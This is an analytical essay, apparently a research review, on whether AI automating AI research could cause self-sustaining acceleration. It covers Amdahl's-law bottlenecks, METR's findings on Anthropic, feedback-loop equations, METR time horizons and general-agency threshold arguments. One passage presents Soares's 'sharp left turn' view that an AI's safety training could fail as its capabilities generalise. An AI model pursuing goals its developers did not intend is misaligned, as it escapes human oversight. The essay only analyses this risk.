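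Amdahl's law shows how much hangs on this disagreement. If making the researchers 40 times as fast only doubled the pace, then about half of the total time would consist of things that faster researchers could not speed up, such as waiting for experiments to run. Even infinitely fast researchers would then bring the speed-up to barely more than two, and the full automation of their work would be no great event. (Neither Anthropic nor Redwood uses this formula, and a model that allowed more substitution would be less restrictive.)

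Newer evidence suggests that the doubling came sooner than Anthropic's estimate implied. METR examined the company's internal data and interviewed its staff between 12 August and 29 October 2026, and published its findings on 5 November. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had been rising at 1.9 times their earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. It estimated AI's share at about 80%, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), but considered that number very uncertain. Taking everything into account, METR thought the true acceleration could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

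Many people had expected a smaller speed-up. The blogger thezvi recalls in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the well-known forecaster Ryan Greenblatt had predicted one of between 1.15 and 1.3 for the year. Anthropic's published estimates rose within weeks from at least 1.5 to 1.7. METR's estimate is higher because it includes models that the company had not yet released, which are a hidden variable in the public data. Thezvi notes that one could still argue from the public models alone that there had been a single step up at Mythos and otherwise no change in the rate.

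The report is an independent analysis, but it uses Anthropic's data, and Anthropic had the right to redact what was not public. Infobae reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. The index covers tasks whose results are easy to check, so it may overstate the improvement in AI generally, and the earlier rate that METR used for comparison may have been unusually slow. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR thinks Anthropic's public risk report in August understated the acceleration.

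A near-doubling of speed is compatible with a strong bottleneck, since by Amdahl's law automating half of the work can produce it. But AI systems at Anthropic led only 26% of the work in August, which by itself could have produced a speed-up of at most 1.35. The difference is probably because AI also makes people faster at tasks they still lead. METR found that AI contributed mainly as an assistant, and Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), took the report to mean that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. If the 26% took no time, people would need to do the other 74% about 1.4 times as fast to reach a speed-up of 1.9. This estimate is rough because growing compute also contributes to the scores.

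The simple bottleneck argument is therefore wrong to treat each task as either human or automated. METR (2026) had raised this point in May, objecting in a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report that the company's argument missed the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation. The milder form of the bottleneck view, which the AI 2027 team and their critics share in Asterisk, is that partial automation speeds research up but not dramatically, though people may disagree about whether a doubling counts as dramatic.

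Ordinary data could contradict the bottleneck account. If human work is the limit, making AI better at the tasks it already does should add less and less to the pace, unless the human part also shrinks or gets faster. It would be strong evidence against fixed proportions if the pace went from twice to five times its old rate while people led the same share of the work and took as long over it as before. To test this, a laboratory would have to publish its task shares and its rate of progress together, in a form that others could check.

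### One last step or a long ramp?

A steep curve in f produces an abrupt change in time only if f rises through the last few per cent quickly. To estimate how quickly that might happen, Tadepalli assumes that a model can do every research task shorter than its time horizon and none that are longer. He also assumes that the lengths of research tasks are distributed like those of the 96 tasks METR uses to measure horizons. Under these assumptions, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work people still do.

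According to METR's figures, the horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023. At that rate, going from 90% automated to 99% would take about 11 months, and going from 99% to 99.9% would take another 11. The maximum speedup under Amdahl's law would rise from 10 times to 100 and then to 1,000. Across Tadepalli's range for the distribution of task lengths, each stage would take between eight months and a little over two years. The limit on the speed of research would therefore rise steeply but without a sudden jump, by about tenfold a year, until something other than human labour became the constraint. Faster research could make the rise steeper still.

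However, task length may be a poor guide to what is hard to automate. People at Anthropic still see their own work as deciding which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach. Anthropic chose 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction, and asked its models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the human's 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model in November 2025. But at 127 other moments, when the human's next move had been strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

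In an Anthropic project published in April 2026, AI agents studied whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers, while two human researchers closed about 23% in about a week. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models. If people still set the direction of research, and this took 5% of the original time, research could still go up to 20 times as fast. Anthropic makes the same argument without a figure, saying that its staff can each steer far more work than before even if Claude never develops good research taste.

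Automating the last human task would also leave other limits in place. Chan and colleagues list compute for experiments, data, and slow processes such as training runs of three months or more. If a laboratory releases a new model every six months and spends three of those months on the main training run, research that took no time at all would only double its pace. Developers can partly get around this by repeatedly improving a model after its main training or by making training more efficient. METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck at Anthropic that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, but it changed its mind about the possible obstacles several times during the review and had little confidence in this conclusion.

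Software can have weak links too. Cunningham and colleagues describe a training process with two necessary parts, only one of which AI helps researchers improve. If each part uses half of the compute, a tenfold cut in one part's compute reduces the total by 45%, and further improvements to that part can never bring the total reduction above 50%. Progress surges and then stalls because AI has not improved the other part, a pattern they call a growth spurt. During the surge, an observer might easily mistake it for the start of a lasting change in the pace of progress.

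They also distinguish research that AI can do from research that AI does. Under their definition, research is automatable once AI can match human researchers' improvements at the same cost, but regulation or slow adoption could keep people employed in it for some time after that. A laboratory could therefore cross the capability threshold with little change in its staff.

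## When would AI-driven research sustain its own acceleration?

Suppose a laboratory makes its training methods twice as efficient, and the better AI that results raises its research effort by half. The easy ideas are now used up, so doubling efficiency again takes twice as much work. With only 1.5 times the effort, the laboratory takes longer to reach the next doubling than it took to reach the last. If the better AI had tripled the research effort, the next doubling would take less time, and the one after that even less.

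AI progress shows self-sustaining acceleration if it keeps speeding up with human labour and compute held fixed. Automation alone doesn't guarantee this. Good thought automation would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion, but Cunningham and colleagues reply that ideas can get harder to find or another input can run short.

### The loop and its three links

Cunningham and colleagues describe AI progress as a loop. More efficient algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to a laboratory's research effort, and more effort finds further improvements to the algorithms. Research effort here combines people, AI workers and compute for experiments into one quantity. The strength of each link is an elasticity, which is the percentage change in one quantity that a 1% change in another causes while everything else stays the same. Multiplying the three elasticities gives the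 loop gain:

loop gain = return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to algorithmic efficiency

Acceleration sustains itself when the loop gain is above one. The return to research is the long-run growth in efficiency for each 1% growth in effort, so it already allows for ideas getting harder to find. (Cunningham and colleagues use the term "loop gain" for the other two links alone. With the return of one that they assume, both usages give the same number.)

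They set the return to research at 1 because efficiency and research inputs seem to have grown about equally fast. By one estimate, the compute needed for a given result falls to a third each year. Laboratories' staff has grown about two- to threefold a year, and the world's AI computing capacity about 3.3-fold. They set the response of capability to efficiency at 6.5, the slope of a line that relates models' ECI scores to the logarithm of their training compute. At that slope, doubling the compute adds about 4.5 points, and they assume that doubling efficiency does the same.

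They have almost no direct evidence on how much a more capable AI adds to research effort, so they calculate how much it would have to add. With the other two values at 1 and 6.5, the response must exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that one extra ECI point must raise research effort by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

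Their rough estimate of the actual figure is 9% per point, based on the survey in which Anthropic's staff credited Mythos Preview with a fourfold gain in output. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released with its coding agent in February 2025, when studies had not shown that AI made engineers any faster. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. The loop gain is then 0.09 × 6.5, or just under 0.6, so progress would slow down if staff and compute stopped growing.

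Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is too high. If the true figure was twofold, each point was worth about 4% and the loop gain was about 0.3. Human labour is also only part of research effort, which lowers the loop gain further.

Other assumptions raise the estimate. Cunningham and colleagues list, but do not use, Anson Ho's (2026) estimate that efficiency across all stages of training grows tenfold a year. If research inputs still tripled, the return to research would be 2.1 and the same 9% would give a loop gain of about 1.2. The average over 16 points may also hide a recent change. If the whole fourfold gain came with the last eight points, each added about 17%, and the loop gain over those points was about 1.1. Cunningham and colleagues expect the response to be rising, since the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2.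 Their 0.6 is a reasonable central guess, but the data behind it can't rule out a loop gain that has recently passed one.

### What an observer would see near the threshold

Cunningham and colleagues also give an equation for how the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency changes over time. They use it to estimate the return to research. We can also use it to work out what the approach to the threshold would look like, which they do not do.

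Call the growth rate of efficiency g. Growing research effort pushes g up, and the increasing difficulty of new ideas pulls it down:

d(ln g)/dt = c × (growth rate of research effort) − b × g

The left side is the proportional rate at which g itself changes. The constant c measures how strongly discovery responds to effort, and b, which is positive, measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Some of the growth in research effort comes from outside the loop, through hiring and buying chips. The rest comes from better algorithms and is proportional to g. Separating these two parts gives

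d(ln g)/dt = a − b(1 − G)g

where G is the loop gain and a is c times the growth in effort that outside inputs provide.

When G is below one and the elasticities stay constant, g settles where the two terms cancel, at a/(b(1 − G)). The settled pace depends on the loop gain as follows:

| Loop gain (G) | Settled growth rate, compared with no feedback |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.6 | 2.5 times |
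| 0.8 | 5 times |
| 0.9 | 10 times |

At G = 1 the braking term disappears, and g grows exponentially as long as outside inputs keep growing. When G is above one, the term changes sign and pushes g up, so growth would accelerate even if a were zero. The rate of change of g is almost the same at G = 0.99 as at G = 1.01, so the path of g bends but does not jump as G crosses one.

If the loop strengthens slowly, progress should therefore speed up a great deal before the threshold. If it strengthens quickly, g may not have time to catch up. To get a sense of scale, set b at 1 and let outside inputs triple research effort each year, which makes a about 1.1. Suppose that progress has settled at some pace and that the loop gain then climbs to one in a straight line. If the climb takes five years, efficiency is growing 5.5 times as fast at the crossing as at the start. With a one-year climb the factor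 is 1.6, and with a six-month climb it is only 1.3. (For a climb of T years, the factor is aT/(1 − e^(−aT)), whatever the loop gain was at the start.)

An acceleration of 1.3, the bottom of the range that METR considered possible at Anthropic, would be easy to miss or explain away. Even a much larger acceleration doesn't by itself show that progress has become self-sustaining. METR's central finding, a near-doubling in the pace of capability gains, is compatible with a loop gain well below one, because starting from almost no feedback, a loop gain of about one half would eventually double the growth rate. The actual loop gain could be higher, because steady growth in compute also contributes to the index and the pace of progress may not have settled yet. It could also be lower, because METR attributed only about 80% of the acceleration to AI.

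Ordinary data could therefore refute a threshold account based on a gradually strengthening feedback loop. If the loop gain had been near 0.9 for several years while staff and compute grew as before, efficiency would be improving about ten times as fast as it would without feedback. A constant rate of efficiency growth inside the laboratories would rule that out.

The account is consistent with flat data only if the loop gain, g, can rise within months. The bottleneck argument suggests why it might. When AI is close to taking over the last human tasks, a small gain in capability can free a great deal of research effort, so effort becomes very responsive to capability. If effort jumped, g would jump too.

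Outsiders can't yet make this check. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the main gaps are how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing inside laboratories, how research spending is divided among people, data, experiments and AI labour, and what share of technical advances AI produces.

### How strong would the loop be after full automation?

If AI did all the research, a laboratory with a fixed number of chips could run twice as many AI researchers each time the compute needed per researcher halved. Research effort would then grow in proportion to efficiency, so the loop gain would equal the return to research. Cunningham and colleagues use a return of 1, at which a fully automated laboratory would improve at a constant exponential rate.

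Chan and colleagues use higher estimates. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill (2025) put the return to research at between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. Chan and colleagues feed the averages from that work into an equation that economists use for innovation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is the quality of the software and E is the effective number of researchers. The exponent λ measures how discovery responds to more researchers, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Under full automation E is proportional to A, so the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β). This rate rises over time if λ is greater than β, that is, if r = λ/β is greater than one.

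With the average values, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, each doubling of A makes growth about 1.31 times as fast, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. Chan and colleagues start from a doubling time of 4.5 months. Growth becomes ten times as fast after about 8.5 doublings, or around 17 months. At that point, a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

This result assumes that r stays constant and that no other bottleneck appears. The estimates of r are also uncertain. In two of the three areas, the 90% credible interval extends below one, in one case as low as 0.38. Tadepalli's table of published estimates also includes a central value of 0.83 for computer chess.

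The average λ, 1.40, also looks suspiciously high. It means that twice as many researchers make discoveries 2.6 times as fast. Economists normally expect λ to be at most one, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. One possible explanation is that compute grew along with the number of researchers and the estimate includes some of its effect, a bias that Chan and colleagues warn of. If λ were 1 and β stayed at 1.01, r would be just below one and the tenfold acceleration would disappear, though a fresh estimate would probably change β as well.

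The true return could also be higher than these estimates. Most of them leave out improvements made after a model's main training. They also treat a better AI as equivalent to a larger number of AIs, but even a vast number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius.

### How long does one trip around the loop take?

If r stayed above one forever, Chan and colleagues' equation would make A infinite at a finite date, and its curve would approach a vertical line, or asymptote. Researchers who use such equations generally expect them to stop holding before that date, but the curve might still describe much of the growth until then. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) argues that growth towards an asymptote is harder to achieve than the equations imply.

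Ord starts from dA/dt = kA^r, where k is a constant. His r equals 1 + λ − β, while the r that Chan and colleagues use equals λ/β. They are easy to confuse because both exceed one exactly when λ exceeds β. Ho and Whitfill's averages give about 1.39 on either definition, but only because β is close to one. With λ = 0.9 and β = 0.5, Ord's r would be 1.4 and Chan and colleagues' would be 1.8.

Ord objects that these equations treat feedback as continuous, but a laboratory has to design, train and start using a better model before that model can help build the next one. He calls the time this cycle takes the generation time. If the generation time can't fall below some minimum, only a finite number of cycles fit in before any given date. Each cycle adds a finite amount to A, so A is still finite on that date, however large the gains are.

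An asymptote requires generation times to shrink so quickly that infinitely many of them add up to a finite period. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described such a case in 1985, with AI researchers who double the speed of their own chips. If the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, then six months, and so on, and the whole infinite series takes four years. If the first generation instead takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year, and so on, the total time has no limit, so there is no asymptote even if each generation brings an enormous gain. An asymptote also requires the gains to add up without limit, but they don't have to grow from one generation to the next.

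Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. An AI can rewrite the software tools around it within seconds, but those tools are a small part of what makes AI good at research. Better pretraining takes months, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-making technology might take decades. He therefore considers it plausible that progress would grow exponentially at human speed, then accelerate as AI shortens the generation time, then grow exponentially at machine speed, and finally level off as it approaches some limit on ability.

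On this view, the period of rising growth rates is a transition between two speeds. The transition would still be a regime change, and Ord stresses that progress could be dangerously fast without any asymptote. A tenfold speed-up would produce a decade of human-paced progress every year.

His analysis also limits what researchers can prove by measuring the loop. If a measure of AI ability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and growth kept rising by ten percentage points a month, the curve would never reach an asymptote, even though the early data look explosive. Whether a curve has an asymptote depends on how the loop behaves over its entire future range, which no measurement covers. Ord would treat an elasticity above one as limited evidence for an explosion and an elasticity below one as limited evidence against it. Close to the threshold, small differences in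 the loop lead to very different futures, and existing measures of AI ability are too noisy to detect those differences.

### Two conditions instead of one

The equations so far combine all AI progress into one quantity. Tadepalli separates capability (the share of research tasks that AI can do) from efficiency (the amount of work it does on those tasks per unit of compute). In his model, acceleration sustains itself only if both improve fast enough. If AI only becomes more efficient, the tasks that people still do limit the pace of research. Learning new tasks isn't enough either, because the laboratory has to spread the same compute over more of them and its AI workforce doesn't grow.

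He tests each condition by comparing the relevant rate of improvement with the growth of research staff, which he puts at about 2.4-fold a year. The compute needed for a fixed result has fallen about 2.5-fold a year. Dividing the logarithm of this rate by that of staff growth gives an efficiency return of 1.07, barely above the required value of one. He derives the capability return of 3.45 from the growth in METR's time horizons, counting only the 46% that researchers attribute to better algorithms.

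Both conditions therefore hold at his best estimates, but the uncertainty is large. Tadepalli drew the inputs 200,000 times from ranges based on published evidence. The efficiency return fell between 0.45 and 2.52 in 95% of the draws, and the capability return between 0.60 and 8.22. Both exceeded one in 49% of draws. He says the 49% figure is not a probability of an intelligence explosion, because the data are too noisy and come from past AI development.

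A more robust result is that efficiency was the weaker condition in 80% of the draws. Estimates of efficiency progress also vary the most, by roughly a factor of ten. An explosion occurred in 85% of the draws in the fastest fifth for efficiency progress and in none of those in the slowest fifth. Good data on how strongly efficiency responds to research effort could therefore test his model in a way that benchmark scores can't. If the response were too weak and remained so, no explosion could follow, however quickly AI learned new tasks.

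Tadepalli's 49% is compatible with the loop gain of 0.6. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI now raises research effort enough to sustain acceleration, while Tadepalli asks whether acceleration would eventually become self-sustaining if efficiency and capability kept responding to research as they have recently. The loop could be too weak today but strengthen as AI takes over more of the work.

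### Compute as a limit on the loop

Self-sustaining acceleration means acceleration with fixed compute, but the historical data come from years when compute grew rapidly. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025) examined whether limited compute for experiments could stop this acceleration. Chan and colleagues report that the limited data suggest software alone can't produce an intelligence explosion if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs.

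Suppose researchers can trust a new method only after testing it at 1% of the scale of the largest run. With a fixed stock of chips, they can do the same number of tests each year, however many ideas their AI produces. More efficient algorithms don't remove this limit, because they improve the tests and the full-scale run equally.

Nobody knows whether experiments must grow in this way. Researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and they might learn to do so more reliably, but some methods show their value only at large scale. Whitfill and Wu also tried to measure how easily research labour can replace experimental compute. Cunningham and colleagues call those findings inconclusive and suggest that laboratories could give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute or, more cheaply, ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice as much of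 either. Tadepalli's model omits experimental compute, so his 49% figure does not account for this limit.

Past algorithmic progress may have depended on compute. Hans Gundlach and colleagues (2025) retrained older AI designs with and without particular innovations, and accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Tadepalli reports that a factor of 2,700 came from changes whose benefit depends on scale, which leaves a factor of about 2.6 from changes that would have helped at any scale.

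Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the danger with an extreme case, in which better algorithms help only until they make full use of the available training compute. After that, further efficiency gains don't raise capability, and the software loop gain falls to zero until the laboratory gets more chips. This seems to me the most serious objection to extrapolating from past returns, since those returns might have been much lower if compute had not grown.

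Compute may not stay fixed, however. More capable AI earns revenue, which can pay for chips and data that make the next AI more capable. This progress would not be self-sustaining in the strict sense, but it could still accelerate. Cunningham and colleagues add these economic loops to the software loop in an extended version of their model. If the software loop contributed 0.6, the economic loops would need to contribute only 0.4 for the total to reach one.

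They don't estimate that contribution, and they expect economic feedback to be slower. This feedback also depends on investors, who provide most of the laboratories' funding, and on public consent to new data centres. In the United States, at least 20 data-centre projects were cancelled because of local opposition in the first three months of 2026.

### Temporary and narrow acceleration

A loop gain above one can later fall below one. In the growth spurts described earlier, the loop gain falls because each further improvement to the part of training that AI speeds up adds less to overall efficiency. Some parts also have little room to improve. For example, code that already uses a chip at 50% of its maximum efficiency can improve at most twofold. A year of self-sustaining acceleration would be remarkable, but it wouldn't prove that the way growth works had changed permanently.

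Acceleration could also remain confined to certain kinds of work, because the loop only requires AI to get better at improving algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues model this by dividing capability into a narrow part, which feeds back into AI research, and a broad part, which raises economic output. Algorithmic efficiency can then accelerate while each doubling of efficiency adds less to broad capability than the last, perhaps because good training data for other work is scarce. They think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. It would probably be concentrated in fields such as software and mathematics, where computers can check answers quickly.

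Popular measures of AI could exaggerate such a change. Ord points out that METR's time horizon could in principle go to infinity without AI becoming infinitely intelligent. An infinite horizon would mean only that an AI could do the kinds of tasks in the test with perfect reliability, however long they were. The AI might still be less creative than a person, or need many more examples to learn something new. Economic output, by contrast, could show almost no effect while AI research was accelerating rapidly.

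A narrow acceleration might still broaden. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that an AI built to improve benchmark scores could discover algorithms that learn from far fewer examples and keep learning while in use. Those algorithms could quickly turn narrow progress into much more general progress.

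## Is there a threshold of general agency?

An AI model that can draft a marketing plan, check a contract and repair a website still can't run a company. Somebody has to assign the jobs, notice when one has gone wrong and decide what to do about it. According to some threshold accounts, AI systems will remain tools until one of them can learn, plan and correct its own mistakes in unfamiliar situations. Such a system would not need separate development for each new field, so many abilities would arrive at about the same time.

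This claim doesn't depend on AI improving itself. Nate Soares and Steven Byrnes, alignment researchers who argue for versions of it, think AI could surpass people without a feedback loop in AI research.

### What today's systems might lack

Soares (2022), in *A central AI alignment problem*, calls the change a "sharp left turn". He expects some team's AI to start generalising well far outside its training, mastering fields like physics, bioengineering and psychology. It would probably not need explicit training for its most skilled feats, just as humans reached the Moon without being bred for rocket engineering. He describes the missing capability only as intelligence general enough to be dangerous, which humans have and chimpanzees don't.

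Soares expects abilities to arrive together because useful thinking has a common structure. Someone who learns arithmetic by counting apples can also use it on money. Similarly, he argues, a system can learn the same lessons about how to think accurately and get things done from many different training tasks, and once it learns them well enough, it can apply them anywhere. He thinks nothing similar pushes the system's goals towards what its developers want, so he expects its safety training to fail at the same moment. Byrnes's review of the debate, *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, also presents the opposite case, that alignment generalises further than capabilities. Either side could be right whether or not the abilities arrive suddenly.

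Today's trends would give little warning of a sharp left turn. Soares predicts that models will keep improving on tests of good behaviour beforehand, and he admits that sceptics are likely to stay sceptical until it is too late. He says that a technical understanding of intelligence, or seeing AI pass certain capability thresholds without a left turn, could change his mind. But he doesn't say which thresholds, only that he hopes to know them when he sees them, so nobody else can use them as a test. He and Yudkowsky later suggested that AI may lack good long-term memory or the ability to keep learning. These suggestions are easier to check because a developer could fix either shortcoming and see what happened.

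Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, expects a different kind of algorithm. He thinks there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that large language models (LLMs) don't have and never will. His evidence is the human brain, whose design has to fit in a fairly small genome, yet people with brains of that design invented farming, science and computers. He guesses that an algorithm of this kind could be trained and run at human level on something like a single gaming graphics card.

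An LLM quickly acquires a lot of human ability by imitating text, but Byrnes thinks imitation also limits how far it can go beyond human knowledge. A brain-like system would have to work everything out from scratch, as the game-playing program AlphaZero did. He argues that anything that could stop such a system from becoming superintelligent would already have stopped it from doing useful intellectual work. He therefore expects the system to look unimpressive for most of its development and improve enormously near the end. He estimates that getting from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligence would take between zero and 30 person-years of research and at most about two years of calendar time.

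The brain shows that a much more efficient learning algorithm is possible, but not that the last steps towards one would be quick. Byrnes expects them to be quick because he can't think of anything that would slow progress down. Some evidence from machine learning suggests otherwise. Several language-model designs quite unlike the transformer, such as Mamba and RWKV, perform only about as well as it does, which suggests a shared limit that new designs haven't removed. But these models all learn by predicting text, so the limit may be specific to that kind of learning.

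Charts of LLM progress would not show Byrnes's algorithm coming, because they measure something else. They could, however, provide evidence against his prediction that no LLM, whatever developers add to it, will ever found a company and grow it to a billion dollars of annual revenue without human help. One success would refute that prediction, but failures so far are only weak evidence for it because his opponents don't expect success yet either.

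In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch gives a more general account of what he calls a "jump to universality", in which a small improvement suddenly lets a system do everything in some domain. Roman numerals need new symbols as numbers get larger, but a system in which a digit's position determines its value can write any number using only ten symbols. A chart of the largest number that people could conveniently write would have risen a little with each new Roman symbol, and no one could have predicted the jump from it. Deutsch thinks people are universal because they can create explanations, an ability that nobody yet knows how to program. He also argues that such jumps happen only in digital systems, because long computations need error correction to stop small errors from accumulating.

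### How error correction lengthens a run

Error correction can be added to the compounding formula for jobs with many steps. Suppose each step goes wrong with probability 0.01, and the system notices and repairs a share c of its errors. An unrepaired error then occurs with probability 0.01(1 − c) per step. The number of steps it can complete with a 50% chance of success is

n = ln(0.5) / ln(1 − 0.01(1 − c))

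| Share of errors repaired (c) | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69 | 22 |
| 0.5 | 138 | 45 |
| 0.9 | 693 | 223 |
| 0.99 | 6,931 | 2,231 |
| 0.999 | 69,314 | 22,314 |

A system that goes from repairing 90% of its errors to repairing 99% can work ten times as long at the same raw error rate. Someone watching single steps might hardly notice the difference. The run length becomes unlimited only when the system repairs every error (c = 1). Below that, each halving of the unrepaired share roughly doubles the run length. If developers halved that share every four months, the run length would double every four months, without the system gaining a missing ingredient or crossing a threshold.

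The formula assumes that repairs take no time or effort and that one missed error ruins the job. It also doesn't show the hardest part, which is noticing the error. Faulty software often fails a test within seconds, but a badly chosen research question may look fine for months. Asking a model to check its own work may not help if it repeats the same mistake when checking. The repair rate could therefore be close to one in programming and much lower in work that depends on judgement.

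### What METR's time horizons show

METR's time horizon is the closest thing to a measurement of run length. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced it. An AI agent's chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and the time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. It measures the difficulty of the tasks, not how long an agent can work unattended.

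GPT-5, released in August 2025, has a horizon of 214 minutes in METR's table of January 2026. METR puts Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours. In May it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of "at least 16 hours". These figures depend heavily on the choice of tasks. METR's first estimate for GPT-5 was 137 minutes, which METR (2026) raised by about 55% after changing the task suite. In March METR also corrected a statistical mistake, which lowered some recent estimates by up to 20%.

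At an 80% success rate, the horizons are much shorter. METR's original figure for GPT-5 was 25 minutes, less than a fifth of its 50% horizon. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) gives about four hours for Mythos Preview. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives no 99% horizon, because measuring one would require many more tasks, and very short ones.

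According to the same page, measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than that length. If a model succeeds on most of the longest tasks, the test has none that are long enough. Models with true horizons of 20 hours and 200 hours could then get similar scores. If Mythos Preview had crossed a threshold of general agency, this test might not have shown it.

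*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update METR published on 20 November 2026, adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models are weaker at judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. AI would show this pattern if it repaired errors well only where it could easily detect them, but also if it lacked the ability to judge ideas.

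The task lengths measured on benchmarks may not carry over to ordinary work. Naam calculates from company data that AI reaches 80% success on tasks of about nine minutes inside Google and 16 minutes inside OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes his upward adjustment for impossible or ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Estimates based on benchmarks are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Part of the gap probably arises because METR times testers who have little background on each task, and an expert who knows the project can be up to ten times as fast, but that wouldn't account for all of it. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than forecasters had projected.

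### Could horizons grow faster than exponentially?

The AI 2027 forecasters argue that each doubling of the horizon should eventually take less time than the one before. Moving from one-minute tasks to one-hour tasks requires new skills, such as making and tracking a plan. Someone who can manage a one-year project already has most of the skills for a two-year project. Once an AI has the general skills, it can complete tasks of any length. Exponential growth with a constant doubling time would never produce an unlimited horizon. But if the first doubling took four months and each later one took 10% less time than the last, infinitely many doublings would fit into 40 months.

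The repair formula can produce the same shape. If the repaired share rises from zero by ten percentage points a year, the run length doubles over the first five years, doubles again over the next two and a half, and becomes unlimited at year ten. This is a genuine threshold model with a smooth cause, because the repaired share rises at a constant rate throughout.

An abrupt change from steadily falling error rates would require the last errors to be as easy to remove as the first, and they probably aren't. If each year's work removed half of the remaining errors instead of a fixed number of percentage points, growth would stay exponential. In a joint essay for Asterisk, the AI 2027 team agreed with Narayanan and Kapoor that handling the long tail of unusual errors is hard. None of them would be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight on an ordinary website at the end of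 2029.

"No upper limit" is also too strong, because people abandon long projects or get them wrong, so a human expert wouldn't have an infinite horizon at 50% success either. The argument works better as a comparison: AI becomes at least as likely as people to succeed at tasks of every length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for human failures raises the estimated horizons by 28–47% but changes the doubling time by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

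The historical data give the argument little support. METR found that an exponential curve fits models released from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a hyperbolic one, which would reach infinity at a finite date. That comparison doesn't settle the question, because growth has since been faster. *METR Time Horizons* (2026) estimates it at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. But it predicts that the pace will drop again once reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, takes up a sizeable share of compute spending. On that reading, developers found a new source of improvement and will use up its easy gains.

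Another problem is that multiplying the time a task takes humans by a fixed factor does not always make it harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. If a model's ability rose at a constant rate, the length of the tasks it could complete would grow quickly over the first range and then more slowly, and an observer could mistake the burst for acceleration.

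### Learning from the world

In the Asterisk essay, Narayanan and Kapoor object to the idea that an AI can have general agency on its own. They treat strong AGI as a joint property of a system and its environment. They don't think a laboratory can build it by scaling up LLMs, because the system would have to learn from real use, which takes time. Suppose an AI has to learn which products sell, and each launch takes three months to produce a clear result. Ten launches in a row would take two and a half years, however fast the AI thinks.

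Byrnes takes almost the opposite view and thinks nobody will need to adapt future AI to each industry. A person can get the hang of operating an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot within hours, and he expects the same of a future AI. People who regard AI as a normal technology expect human engineers to do the adapting, while many who expect LLMs to reach AGI think that AI will do it.

Much of this disagreement depends on how many attempts an AI needs to learn a job. If it needs ten, real-world feedback will slow it only where each attempt takes months. If it needs ten thousand, Narayanan and Kapoor's limit applies almost everywhere. Companies could shorten the wait by pooling experience from thousands of copies of the AI, but that works poorly when each firm's problems are different or when attempts are expensive.

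Narayanan and Kapoor accept that strong AGI within a decade would mean their view had failed. But they argue in AI as Normal Technology that people may not know whether "AGI" has been built, even in hindsight, partly because the concept is vague. They are therefore turning their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project for testing AI agents, into a warning system for specific capability thresholds in particular fields.

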